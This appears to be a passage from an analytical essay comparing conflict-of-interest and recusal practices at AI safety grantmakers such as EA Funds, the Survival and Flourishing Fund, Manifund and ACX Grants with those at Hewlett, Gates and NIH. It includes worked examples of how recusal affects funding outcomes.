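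The recused manager can still answer questions and offer an opinion, much as an outside referee would. Vollmer gave the example of a manager who is a close friend of one of the grantees on a community-building application. The manager steps aside but comments on the version of the application that the fund normally sends to referees. The lead investigator adds these comments to the evaluation and makes sure the other managers take them into account appropriately.

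### The case for stepping aside in private

Vollmer had argued for this approach in May 2020, in his reply to Habryka's draft. He thought recusal had few downsides, since the other managers could still vote for the grant and the recused manager could still share information. Recusal would also force the others to investigate more, which Habryka wanted anyway.

Under the interim policy, a manager can tell the chair "I have a conflict with this one" without revealing an affair, a family matter or the applicant's private life. People are more likely to report awkward ties if they can keep the details private. Under the 2020 draft, a manager who wanted to vote had a reason to decide that a relationship wasn't "substantial", because otherwise the fund would publish it.

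Default recusal is also simpler because somebody else makes the decision, so the fund doesn't rely on donors to catch bias. Few people who gave the fund $200 would have studied a payout report, and even an attentive reader couldn't easily tell how much a friendship had affected a manager's judgement.

However, secrecy about the type of tie makes it harder for the lead investigator in the community-building example to decide how much weight to give a recused colleague's opinion. Strong praise from the applicant's best friend should count for less than the same praise from someone who worked with the applicant for a month, but the investigator may know only that the colleague has some conflict. The conflict could even be a rivalry, in which case the investigator should discount criticism instead of praise.

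### The exception for irreplaceable managers

Default recusal causes the most difficulty when nobody else can judge the application. In that case, the first step under the interim policy is to consider passing the application to another good grantmaker. If that would be difficult, EA Funds prefers an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation or a much worse one. The chair and the executive director should first discuss the case carefully and consider extra precautions.

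Vollmer's second example involves a technical AI safety researcher who lives with the only person knowledgeable about the research area. Other grantmakers in the area are too busy or, in EA Funds' view, don't have great judgement. EA Funds would discuss the conflict, possibly bring in the executive director or the trustees, and might still make the grant.

This is a reasonable answer to Habryka's worry that recusal stops a fund from using its best-informed people. It's also more demanding than the corresponding part of Coefficient Giving's policy, because EA Funds considers other funders first and requires two senior people to discuss the case.

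But EA Funds doesn't require managers to disclose conflicts or recusals in its public reports, even when it uses the exception, though they may if they find it useful. A manager who voted to fund a housemate had to accept publication under the 2020 draft, whereas the interim policy allowed a housemate's judgement to be the main basis for a grant without any donor learning about it. Requiring publication of only these exceptions would have protected most managers' privacy while telling donors when the normal safeguard didn't apply.

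The policy is fairly explicit about penalties. The chair or executive director would recommend greater caution in a mild case and issue a warning in a moderate one. In a severe case, EA Funds would remove the manager and return "grant funding". It's unclear whether this means the grantee would have to repay the money or EA Funds would return it to donors. This matters a lot to a grantee who has done nothing wrong and has already spent the grant on salaries.

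### Recusal in practice

Linch (2022), in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, described working under these rules as a guest manager. Linch at first stepped aside over even small conflicts, but later adopted what seemed to be the normal practice among grantmakers. Under that practice, a grantmaker would definitely recuse themselves over a romantic relationship, very likely over employment or housing ties, and probably over a close friendship. For other relationships, the default was to disclose the tie internally and carry on. Linch also tried to avoid becoming too friendly with grantees, which prevents some conflicts but may mean learning less about their work.

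Vollmer's successor as head of EA Funds thought that this was consistent with the interim policy. When managers were unsure, the successor or the fund's chair advised them, often suggesting that they carry on as usual or join the discussion without voting. These were presumably the less clear cases, since a manager whose partner had applied wouldn't need to ask, but the advice was often milder than the written default, which kept managers out of both the discussion and the vote.

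The table compares the fund's approaches with Linch's account.

| Tie to the applicant | 2019 practice | 2020 draft | 2022 interim policy | Linch's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current partner | Probably no vote | No vote | No discussion or vote by default | Definite recusal |
| Housemate | Extra outside feedback | May vote if the fund publishes the tie | No discussion or vote by default | Very likely recusal |
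| Close friend | Noted internally and published | Disclosed, may vote | No discussion or vote by default | Probable recusal |
| Ordinary friend | No specific rule | No disclosure needed | Depends on the risk of bias | Internal disclosure, no recusal by default |

Applicants sometimes couldn't help spot conflicts, such as a former boss on the committee, because they didn't know who the managers were. In 2021 EA Funds began using guest managers and initially planned to name them only in the payout reports, about two months later. It published the names after a forum user asked about them.

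The interim policy also did little about standing ties between institutions. When Asya Bergal became the fund's chair in 2021, she had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy, which has given money to EA Funds. The March 2021 announcement disclosed this dual role, and EA Funds judged that the benefits outweighed the downsides. In 2023 the two organisations said they wanted more separation, and Bergal planned to step down as chair. Recusal from individual grants wouldn't have solved this problem, because the chair helps set the fund's direction and handles other managers' conflicts.

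### Which rules apply in 2026

The 2020 draft probably never became official policy. Habryka and Vollmer were still arguing about its basic approach in May 2020, and there seems to be no public statement that the fund adopted it. EA Funds had some kind of conflict policy by March 2021, but the interim text posted ten months later differs from the draft on recusal and publication. The managers may have followed parts of the draft informally in the meantime.

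EA Funds doesn't seem to have published a final version of the interim policy either. In the discussion of Linch's post, Vollmer's successor called the interim policy the most up-to-date version and still intended to publish a polished one, but didn't know when there would be time. *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*, an undated EA Funds help page about a sister fund, mentions an "EA Funds Conflict of Interest policy" but describes only one rule, that managers closely associated with a potential grantee must recuse themselves from advocating for the grant. That's narrower than staying out of the discussion and the vote, but it may be a summary of a longer rule.

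Meanwhile, the fund became less open in general. Linch wrote in 2022 that its reputation for extreme transparency was fading, partly because the managers had deliberately chosen other priorities. When Bergal stepped down, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that the broader community had fairly little insight into its current operations. Donors therefore lost both the required disclosures proposed in the draft and much of the detail that might have helped them judge grants themselves.

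EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that it was closing the fund and launching a successor, according to the forum's topic page, *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The outgoing managers kept the final say over most of the remaining money. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* mentions conflicts only in connection with Lightcone's fees, so it isn't clear what a manager should do if a friend applies for that money.

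The successor is part of EA Funds, so the interim policy or a later internal version may well apply to it. The launch announcement doesn't mention conflicts of interest. EA Funds promises public grant reports every quarter, with write-ups explaining a representative selection of grants. Those write-ups could disclose conflicts, but only for the selected grants.

The new fund also has a smaller team. At launch it had one full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and was hiring an associate. If Lundin has a conflict, EA Funds may have to give the decision to a junior colleague, its director or another funder. Full-time staff have more time than the old managers did to investigate a colleague's contacts, but default recusal is harder with two grantmakers than with a committee. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can says in *Transformative AI Fund* that it hasn't yet assessed the new fund. EA Funds expects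 to publish the fund's first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

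## Many separate decision-makers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in regranting programmes

When a manager stepped aside at the Long-Term Future Fund, the other managers still had to reach a joint decision on the application. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) each direct a separate share of the money, so the others can carry on if one steps aside. Recusal therefore tends to hurt the applicant less than it would on a small committee. But a recommender who hides a tie to an applicant can direct money to that applicant without anyone else's agreement.

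### How valuations become grants

SFF and Tallinn list candidates for each round and invite some of them to be recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn looked for a range of views and a mix of new and returning people, and made part of the selection at random.

The recommenders skim the eligible applications and investigate some more closely. They enter their valuation of each project as a curve. In 2021, the software drew this curve from three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which extra money stops being useful, and how sharply the value falls in between. By default, the value fell in a straight line.

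The recommenders then meet several times. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. They can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.

The software then simulates the spending. In the 2021 version, recommenders took turns giving $1,000 to whichever project they thought would do the most good with it, given what the project already had. They could also leave money with Tallinn for later rounds. The 2024 and 2025 simulations also included an artificial recommender based on the average of everyone's curves, which directed $3.58 million in 2025.

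Suppose a recommender, Ben, thinks that the first dollar to applicant X is worth 10 points and that X has no use for more than $200,000. If the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, the next dollar after X has received *n* dollars is worth 10 × (1 − *n*/200,000) points. If every dollar to Ben's next-best project is worth 6 points, he stops funding X when it has $80,000. If a colleague has already given X $60,000, Ben adds only $20,000.

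If Ben decides that X could use $400,000, his stopping point doubles to $160,000, even though he values the project's first dollar no more than before. A recommender can therefore help a friend by accepting an optimistic estimate of how much money the project could use, without overstating its merits.

An odd-looking curve is weak evidence of favouritism if recommenders sometimes enter curves that don't match their views by mistake. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critique by a recommender in that year's round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves initially gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the critic objected, though a commenter who thought they might be that colleague said the original figures made more sense in context.

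### Declaring a tie and losing the power to fund

SFF doesn't seem to have published a written conflict-of-interest policy. One of the recommenders in the 2021 round gave the fullest public description of its rule.

Under that rule, recommenders reviewed the applications before the first meeting and declared any conflicts. The group voted on the declared conflicts at the meeting, and voted again if a new one came up later. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, and couldn't direct money to that applicant.

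Coefficient Giving leaves this judgement to its lawyers, and EA Funds to a fund's chair. SFF's recommenders probably understand each other's friendships better than a lawyer would, but they are also more likely to share friends.

The group made its own judgement about each person's conflicts. The recommender who described the rule often wrote for LessWrong, a forum run by Lightcone Infrastructure, and had a close friend on Lightcone's team. When Lightcone applied, this recommender wasn't sure that they needed to step aside, but the group decided there was a conflict. The recommender later agreed, partly because Lightcone wanted to make life easier for people similar to the recommender. At the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, by contrast, colleagues had always agreed with the conflicted manager's own view.

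Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each direct $100,000 independently, and would give applicant X $60,000, $40,000 and nothing respectively, for a total of $100,000. If Ana has a conflict and recuses herself, X still gets $40,000 from Ben, and Ana's $60,000 goes to other projects. If the three decided by majority vote instead, Ana's recusal would leave Ben and Chloe tied, and X might get nothing.

X could also get more than $40,000, because Ben may give more once he sees that Ana's money isn't there. In the earlier example with the curve, he added $20,000 to a colleague's $60,000. Without the colleague, he would give the whole $80,000 himself if he had the money, and X would lose nothing from the recusal.

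That depends on another recommender valuing the project about as highly. If only Ana understands why X is good, the other two will give it nothing, even if the system works as intended. In 2021 other recommenders often made up for a recusal, but the recommender with ties to Lightcone believed that stepping aside had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

Ana's missing valuation may also affect X through the artificial average recommender. If the software counts it as zero, X gets less money because of its connection to Ana. This doesn't happen if the software averages only the remaining valuations. SFF doesn't say in its announcements which method it uses.

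The rule also affects which relationships are useful to an applicant. The 2021 recommender advised applicants to get to know insiders without creating a clear conflict. Recommenders were short of time and often relied on their existing impressions or on people they trusted. An applicant on good terms with four recommenders may therefore do better than a close friend of just one, and the four may have nothing to declare.

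### What one recommender can do

If Ana doesn't declare her tie, X gets her $60,000 even if Ben and Chloe both think the project is poor. On a five-person committee that decides by majority vote, she would have to persuade two colleagues.

The sums are much larger in practice. In 2025 the six recommenders in SFF's Main Track directed $14.97 million, an average of about $2.5 million each. The three in its Freedom Track, which funds efforts to prevent concentrations of power, directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million each. SFF had expected that whole track to direct $2 million to $4 million. It doesn't publish individual shares, so some recommenders may have directed much more than the average. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86% of the round went to AI.

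Recommenders can also influence how their colleagues allocate money. In 2021, one recommender asked a question in a meeting that led a colleague to support the EA Infrastructure Fund much more generously than the questioner wanted. If a question can have that effect by accident, a recused recommender's answers can presumably affect a friend's application too. The rule allows those answers despite this risk so that the other recommenders can get information they need.

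SFF's valuations may also influence other donors. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses the recommenders' curves to suggest where another $5 million or $15 million could go. A bias in one recommender's curve would carry over into those suggestions.

Tallinn is the main check on a biased recommender. He can give that person less money to direct, adjust the final grants, or not invite them again. In 2021 the recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least. But Tallinn can't correct for a tie he doesn't know about. Because the money is his own, he has a good reason to care about favouritism, though he can have conflicts too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that funders like Tallinn are heavily invested in AI.

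The other recommenders might notice a conflict of interest, but they're busy. In 2026 SFF asked them to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, and form opinions on at least 50. *SFF is very suboptimal* is an account by a recommender who had expected from SFF's guidance to spend 30 hours on the round, found that it took much longer, and didn't think they had read a single application in full.

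Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the rounds, replied that recommenders had divided up the proposals they would investigate in depth. This is a sensible way to save time, but it makes the other recommenders rely more on whoever investigated a particular applicant. Someone who has only skimmed the application is unlikely to notice that a colleague has left something out.

Recommenders who dislike a grant can object in public, but their objection doesn't stop it. In the 2021 round, each recommender could initially keep a grant off the public list, though the applicant would still get the money. The group unanimously gave up this power because it wanted to be transparent, and because leaving a grant on the list could look like endorsing it.

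In later rounds, SFF put an asterisk next to a grant if one recommender wanted to disendorse it publicly, and two if more than one did. Grants to the Charter Cities Institute in 2024 and Ovelle Bio in 2025 had two asterisks, and Zig Zag Technology's 2025 grant had one. SFF doesn't publish who objected or why, so an asterisk could reflect worries about a conflict, doubts about the project, or a rivalry.

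### Anonymous recommenders

SFF lets recommenders decide whether to make their names public. Many have chosen not to:

| Round | Amount recommended | Recommenders | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, second half | $9.6 million | 6 | 3 |
| 2024 | $19.01 million | 12 | 6 |
| 2025 | $34.33 million | 12 | 3 |

Anonymity keeps applicants from lobbying the recommenders, and it may make it easier to turn down a friend, who will never know who made the decision. The internal checks still work because the recommenders meet and know who their colleagues are.

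An outsider can't check for ties between an applicant and an unnamed decision-maker, even obvious ones such as a recommender working for the applicant. When recommenders are named, anyone can at least compare their names with the list of grants. In 2021, one of the three named recommenders was Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, and Lightcone received a grant in that round. The conflict rule barred him from directing any money to it, so he presumably stepped aside, but readers wouldn't have known to ask about this without his name.

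SFF allows recommenders to publish their own valuations as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who want it. A named recommender could publish theirs to show that they had entered nothing for their own organisation, but SFF doesn't require this.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025

From the names and totals for the 2025 round, an outsider can work out that two of the six Main Track recommenders led an organisation the round recommended for funding. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares were the chief executive and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, and the round recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI.

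This no longer looks like a serious conflict once one checks which recommenders the money came from. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $1,561,000 of it, about 97%, came from the Freedom Track, and the other $46,000 came from the Main Track. The Fairness Track and the artificial average recommender contributed nothing.

So Bourgon and Soares can't have directed more than $46,000 to their own organisation, MIRI. If SFF still applied the 2021 rule, they directed none of it, and the money came from recommendations by some of the other four Main Track recommenders: Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two anonymous people. SFF's announcement doesn't list recusals, and the small amount is consistent with both of them stepping aside or with their entering low valuations for MIRI.

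The Freedom Track recommenders were Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one anonymous person. Outsiders can't tell whether the anonymous recommender had a tie to MIRI, whether Bourgon or Soares answered questions about MIRI, or whether conversations elsewhere in the round influenced these recommenders. SFF noted that recommenders in 2025 often evaluated applications outside their own track.

The previous round offers some evidence that the Freedom Track's recommenders had their own reasons for supporting MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that MIRI's entire $54,000 came from that track, and that Watson and Mowshowitz were on the track that year too. Bourgon and Soares weren't among the named recommenders, though six people were anonymous.

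However, MIRI's share of the Freedom Track's money rose from under 2% in 2024 to about 11% in 2025. MIRI may have asked for more, or the third recommender may have been especially keen. SFF also introduced matching pledges that year and boosted the valuations of applicants who accepted them. The recommendation for MIRI consisted of $215,000 it had already been awarded through early grants and a $1,392,000 pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar until the end of 2025. To receive the full pledge, MIRI had to raise the same sum from other donors, a check that doesn't depend on the recommenders.

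MIRI was also the receiving charity for half of the $593,000 that the round recommended for the Eisenstat Research Program, including $251,000 from the Main Track. This is a weaker tie than a grant to MIRI itself, because the money supports that programme and not MIRI's general work. But a receiving charity may charge a fee, and its staff may care about the projects it hosts. The 2021 description of the conflict rule doesn't cover this kind of tie, and there is no public record of how Bourgon, Soares and their colleagues treated it.

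### Balsa in 2024

Mowshowitz founded Balsa, a small policy nonprofit whose legal name is the Balsa Policy Institute. In the 2024 round, when he was one of three Freedom Track recommenders, Balsa received a recommendation for $33,000, all of it from that track.

The sum is only about 1% of what the track directed, but the track totals are less reassuring than they are for MIRI because they don't rule out that Mowshowitz funded his own organisation. If he stepped aside, as the 2021 rule would have required, the $33,000 came from Watson or the anonymous third recommender, or both. This is the most likely explanation, since a founder's tie to his own nonprofit is an obvious conflict and his colleagues would have known about it, but it remains an inference because SFF didn't publish recusals in 2024 either.

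SFF could settle questions like this without publishing anything private. It already uses asterisks to mark grants that recommenders disendorse, and could use another symbol for grants where a recommender recused themselves. If the recommender founded the organisation, the reason would usually be obvious. If the recommender was unnamed or had a personal tie, the symbol would show only that someone had followed the recusal rule.

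### Speculators and the advisory panel

The recommenders' conflict rule may not cover the Speculators, who approve SFF's early grants. SFF's public guidance for the 2026 round doesn't mention conflicts of interest, but Speculators also have their own instructions, which may mention them.

A Speculator works much like a regrantor. In early 2022 several had budgets of $200,000 each. SFF later adjusts these budgets through a system it calls "impact futures", which presumably rewards Speculators whose choices do well in a later round. That discourages them from funding a friend's bad project, but does little to stop them from favouring a friend's good project over an equally good one from a stranger, because recommenders may like the friend's project too.

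The recommenders can't undo an early grant. In 2024, a lab at the Australian National University would have received $32,000 based on their valuations, but Speculators had already approved $480,000, and the lab was due to keep the larger amount. There's no sign that this grant involved a conflict of interest, but if an early grant did, a later, more careful review wouldn't protect Tallinn from it. Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026 alone.

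SFF also lets recommenders invite organisations to apply. A recommender can add a project to the round without a Speculator's approval, so one person could invite an application, bring it into the round and then fund it. This is a good way to find promising outsiders, but it makes declaring ties particularly important, because nobody else has to be interested in the project.

In 2026 SFC added another group whose members may have conflicts of interest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes nine organisations that advise SFC on proposed grants that might do harm. SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals and respond positively or negatively, or abstain. It then decided which grants to make possible.

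SFC chose organisations that it had worked with or recommended funding to, especially ones active in the same areas as the proposed grants. They know the work well, but some will be competing with the applicants for staff, attention or SFF's own money. Four have agreed to be named:

- the Center for AI Safety
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI
- FAR AI
- the Foundation for American Innovation

In 2025 SFF recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $919,000 for FAR AI and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. An adviser who wanted to block a rival's grant could describe it as too risky.

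The panel's opinions aren't binding, though SFC's early messages to recommenders and Speculators wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants. SFC typically tells both groups how many opinions were positive and negative, but only SFC staff and the funders see who gave each opinion. This encourages frank answers, but it also means a recommender who sees three negative opinions can't tell whether they came from competitors. SFC can tell, and could discount them, but its description of the panel includes no rule on conflicts.

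SFF may have another policy. A second recommender from the 2026 round, commenting on *SFF is very suboptimal*, held back their biggest concern because SFF had asked them to wait until it settled a final policy in September. They didn't say what the concern was. SFC updated its description of the panel on 9 September, so the policy may have been about the panel. It could also have been about limits on funding advocacy, which the critique mentions. Neither kind of policy would necessarily change how recommenders handle conflicts of interest involving friends and employers.

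SFF planned to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September and its special-theme recommendations by the end of November. It doesn't seem to have published either set yet, so it's too early to compare the new names and grants in the same way.

### Regrantors at Manifund

Regranting divides the decisions further. At SFF, several recommenders see the same application, but a regrantor at Manifund may be the only person who has looked at a project.

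This makes recusal worse for the applicant. If a regrantor with $50,000 wants to fund a housemate's research but steps aside, nobody else automatically considers the project. Another regrantor would have to find it, evaluate it, and spend part of their own budget on it. A strict recusal rule would therefore block many of these grants unless Manifund also had a way to pass them to someone else.

Manifund relies more on openness, generally putting projects on public pages where regrantors explain their grants and other users can comment. The format for these explanations has included a heading for conflicts of interest, and Manifund's staff review a grant before paying it. This approach is closer to the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft than to SFF's, since someone with a conflict may still make the decision, but readers can learn about the conflict.

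Unlike a payout report that comes out months later, the public page lets anyone who knows about an undisclosed tie mention it beside the regrantor's case for the grant. But this works only if such a person reads the page and is willing to embarrass someone who may later have money to give them. It isn't clear which ties, if any, would lead Manifund to refuse a grant outright.

Splitting a budget among regrantors limits the damage any one of them can do. A regrantor with $50,000 can't give a friend $500,000 without help. Splitting the budget also limits each recommender at SFF, but the average Freedom Track recommender in 2025 directed almost as much money as Manifund expects to give in total in 2026.

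### ACX Grants

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs the ACX Grants programme. He gets advice on applications but makes the final choices himself. If a friend of his applies, no committee can take over, so he would have to leave the decision to an adviser or explain the friendship to readers and donors. It isn't clear whether he follows a fixed rule in such cases.

Unlike SFF's readers, Alexander's readers know who makes the decisions. He has also written publicly for years, so regular readers know something about his views and social circle. But they can't see which applications he rejected, or whether an adviser had a tie to an applicant.

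Alexander was a named SFF recommender in 2024 as well. *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, a page in an archive of material from his blog, includes an announcement that he would help evaluate SFF's grants again and that the next ACX Grants round was provisionally planned for the following winter. He could therefore evaluate a friend, or someone he has fallen out with, at both funders.

Some people evaluate grants in several rounds or for several funders. Mowshowitz was an SFF recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, and Habryka has evaluated grants for both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. They were presumably invited back because they did the job well. But a donor might think an applicant with grants from three funders has three independent endorsements, even if the same person recommended two of the grants.

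## The critics' case for outside standards and independent checks

At every funder described so far, insiders decide how much a tie matters, and applicants usually can't see what they decided or why. Critics want funders to publish their rules and have someone independent check that staff follow them.

The critics' argument doesn't depend on an example of a bad grant. Suppose two funders have identical conflict policies, but staff at one report every tie and step aside when they should, while staff at the other fill in the forms and change nothing else. If neither funder publishes its policy or its recusals, outsiders see only a list of grants and an assurance that the funder takes conflicts seriously. Because the careless funder would give the same assurance, it gives outsiders no reason to trust the careful one.

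In the forum discussion of Habryka's 2020 draft for the Long-Term Future Fund, a commenter wrote that the end of public disclosure at Open Philanthropy made them trust its work significantly less, because any given decision might be unfairly biased. Another commenter thought that much of the damage from conflicts comes from lost trust, even where nobody misuses power, and suggested a "pub test", which asks whether the patrons of an average pub would find the process legitimate or fishy.

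Rejected applicants can't contact a donor such as Dustin Moskovitz, so it doesn't help them much if a funder answers that its donors are free to question it. A better answer is that even a secret policy has some value, because staff know the rule and may notice when a colleague breaks it. That gives outsiders a little reason to trust the funder, and they would have more if they could read the rule too.

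### Publishing the policy

Kaufman (2023) made the most modest demand in *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, asking organisations that already had a policy to put it online. He pointed out that Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates all did this, while the EA Funds website repeatedly mentioned a policy without linking to it. He also couldn't find public policies for several other effective altruism organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and Founders Pledge.

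Publishing a policy takes very little effort, and the responses to the post suggest that it helps. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, shared its policies about three hours after the post appeared. Within minutes of getting access, Kaufman noticed that the board's policy seemed to cover only financial conflicts, and that the staff policy didn't make clear when two employees who had started dating had to report it. Rethink Priorities had a separate policy on personal relationships, but outsiders wouldn't have known to ask about it. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, published its policy a month after the post. Open Philanthropy had published its summary by April 2024, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

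Kaufman also disclosed, in two sentences, that his wife worked for CEA and sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that his employer had received money from Open Philanthropy.

### Dating and new relationships

Julia Wise wrote *COI policies for grantmakers* in July 2023 as part of a project on reforms in effective altruism, and CEA hosts the guidance on its website. Wise thought ordinary workplace policies were designed for cases such as giving a contract to a brother's company, and didn't deal with a grantmaker whose whole social community sees them as someone who can hand out money.

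The guidance recommends that grantmakers not ask out or date anyone they have funded. An exception could apply once some time has passed, one of them has changed roles, and the funding relationship no longer matters. If a serious conflict develops anyway, the grantmaker or the programme should tell the grantee that someone else will decide on any future applications. Wise recommends telling grantees the same thing when an existing relationship is serious enough to require recusal.

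Recusal protects the grantee as well as the donor. Someone whose salary depends on a grant may find it hard to turn down the person who approved it, or to break up with them before a renewal. Disclosure to colleagues doesn't help much with that, but a promise that somebody else will handle the renewal does, provided the grantee believes it and the grantmaker has no informal say.

The rule would have covered a gap in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 practice, when a manager started dating a potential grantee after the votes were final. Open Philanthropy's 2025 policy summary doesn't discourage investigators from starting a relationship with a grantee.

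On other ties, Wise was milder than some critics. She suggested that grantmakers should disclose friendships and shared housing but need not recuse themselves, and that those who prefer privacy could report only that they have a conflict. The guidance also covers people whom many policies overlook, including volunteers, regrantors and informal advisers whom a funder regularly asks about applicants. Wise wanted the policy to be public, or at least available to applicants, so that they could recognise a breach. For example, an applicant who knows that grantmakers shouldn't date grantees can complain about an invitation to dinner instead of wondering whether it is normal.

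### A third party, a board and people from elsewhere

The commenter who proposed the pub test also suggested a way to pass it without publishing details of anyone's private life. Managers would report any tie that a reasonable person might think had influenced them. A third party within the organisation would then choose a remedy and make a formal record, usually after a single exchange of emails. The Australian Public Service has a similar system, which also covers grants. An official reports the tie to the agency head or a senior manager, who decides how to handle it and records the decision. The record is private but available if someone raises a concern later.

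Coefficient's legal team and the chair of an EA Funds committee already do much of this, but a process for handling complaints is missing. A rejected applicant who suspects a conflict doesn't know whether a record exists, or whether anyone besides the people who made the decision would look at it.

An outside board could do that. Habryka himself suggested a small one with authority over difficult cases in the 2020 discussion, but he came to lean against it. He expected its members to have even less time than the fund's part-time managers, and he had seen dysfunctional organisations keep adding boards until nobody had much at stake in any decision. A supporter of the idea replied that the board would only need to prevent huge errors, and that charities need an extra check because they don't face market pressure. Another commenter warned that respected people might not want to be associated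 with a policy they considered lax.

Habryka's point about time is persuasive for a small, part-time fund. It's much weaker for Coefficient, which could easily pay a few outsiders to review its hardest cases.

One commenter also wanted several decision-makers with fewer romantic, social and geographic ties to the Bay Area. Habryka replied that he was the only fund manager living there. His reply addresses only the geographic ties. People in Oxford and Berkeley go to many of the same events, so a manager who lives far from an applicant can still have close personal ties to them. A funder could keep well-connected people as investigators, to retain their knowledge of the field, and have someone less connected approve the grants they investigate.

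### What funders outside the field require

Large foundations have the same problem in a milder form, and they still fund people they know. The Packard Foundation's *2024 Trustee Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) expressly allows grants to charities that share directors with the foundation. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) is similar, and notes that the foundation's founders were close to Stanford University. Critics who want AI safety funders to adopt normal standards are therefore not asking for a ban on such grants.

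Hewlett's policy counts a tie as an apparent conflict if a "skeptical viewer" might reasonably think it could taint the decision with self-interest. By default, the person with the tie abstains and provides information only if the others request it. Directors must also leave the room after answering questions, and someone must record the abstention in writing. If a grantee employs a director or a staff member's relative, the grant can't fund that person's pay.

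The Gates Foundation relied more on judgement, at least in the available versions of its policy, from 2008 and 2010. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2010) required employees to step back from managing a grant if they had worked for the grantee within the past six months. If the job had ended six to 12 months earlier, they only had to disclose it and take some care about appearances. In other cases the remedy varied, but staff had to record both the conflict and the remedy in the grant's due diligence file and send the legal team a copy.

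At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public funder of medical research, reviewers report potential conflicts in advance. A scientific review officer, who runs the review but doesn't score applications, decides how to handle them. NIH's guidance for reviewers who are federal employees lists the people who can create a conflict, including spouses, family, close personal friends, and anyone the reviewer has worked with on research in the past three years. *NIH's management of conflict of interest* (Spotila, 2017) describes the "out of room" rule for some of these ties, under which a reviewer who has recently published with an applicant leaves before the panel discusses that application but can still score the others.

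Recusing reviewers only from applications where they have a conflict leaves a loophole, because applications compete with each other. Suppose a panel can fund five of ten projects, and a reviewer's former co-author is in sixth place. The reviewer leaves the room while the panel discusses the co-author's project, then returns and gives the fifth-placed project a low score. The co-author may now get the money, even though the reviewer took no part in judging their project.

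The Science for Progress Initiative's *SfPI Conflict of Interest Policy* closes this loophole. The initiative is part of J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. Anyone with a material conflict over one proposal has to stay out of the whole funding round. Submitting a proposal always counts as a material conflict, as does being the spouse, partner, parent, child or sibling of someone named on one. The co-chairs decide whether other ties count. They may still ask a recused person for a written review in their area of expertise, but they must label it and can't count it towards the minimum number of reviews.

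Under the policy, if fewer than two board members are without a conflict, the two with the weakest conflicts meet and vote. This addresses a concern from the 2020 discussion of Habryka's draft that an applicant with ties to several managers might have nobody left to assess them.

| | Hewlett | Gates (2010) | NIH | Science for Progress Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the remedy | The policy sets abstention as the default | The employee's manager, with the legal team | The scientific review officer | The co-chairs |
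| What the recused person misses | The decision on that grant | Authority over that grant, if the manager requires it | Often the discussion and scoring of that application | The whole round |
| Written record | Minutes or grant memo | Due diligence file | Reviewers certify their conflicts | All disclosures and decisions |
| Main exception | Approved seats on grantee boards | Exceptions in "appropriate circumstances" | Waiver if review would otherwise be impractical | The two least-conflicted members vote |

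SFF would find it hard to copy a rule requiring recusal from the whole round. A recommender there skims about 200 applications. If each application independently had a 2% chance of posing a material conflict, the recommender would have less than a 2% chance of having no conflicts. SFF would have to rely on its least-conflicted recommenders almost every time. The rule could work better if it covered only family and partners, since those conflicts are rarer and give recommenders a stronger motive to mark down a rival.

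Another NIH rule may suit SFF better. Under federal regulations, members of a panel that meets regularly are presumed to have relationships with each other, so a different panel reviews a member's own application. When a recommender's organisation applies to SFF, fellow recommenders evaluate it, though the separate tracks provide some distance.

Hewlett, Gates and the Science for Progress Initiative publish their rules but don't require publication of individual conflicts, which they record in minutes and internal files. By that standard, the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 payout reports were unusually open, and Coefficient's silence about individual grants is fairly normal. However, Coefficient's public summary is less specific than these policies about when someone has to step aside.

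### Making people follow the rules

When Peter Wildeford shared Rethink Priorities' policies with Kaufman, he expected most of the value to come from detecting conflicts and enforcing the rules, and little from a written policy that staff don't understand. He was probably right, and detection and enforcement are harder for outsiders to check than a policy's wording.

A grantmaker can check for conflicts by searching for the grantee's name instead of relying on staff to remember their ties. Under an older Gates policy from 2008, staff could search a database for a potential grantee to see whether any employee had reported a link to it. Grants managers ran the same check before finalising the paperwork, and staff had to record the result even if they found nothing. This would probably catch a board seat that an investigator had reported and later forgotten. It could still miss a friendship,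 because the database contained only what employees had chosen to report.

NIH has reviewers certify their conflicts before and after the meeting. The second certification may reveal a tie that a reviewer recognised only during the discussion. It also makes it harder for someone who hid a conflict to claim later that they forgot.

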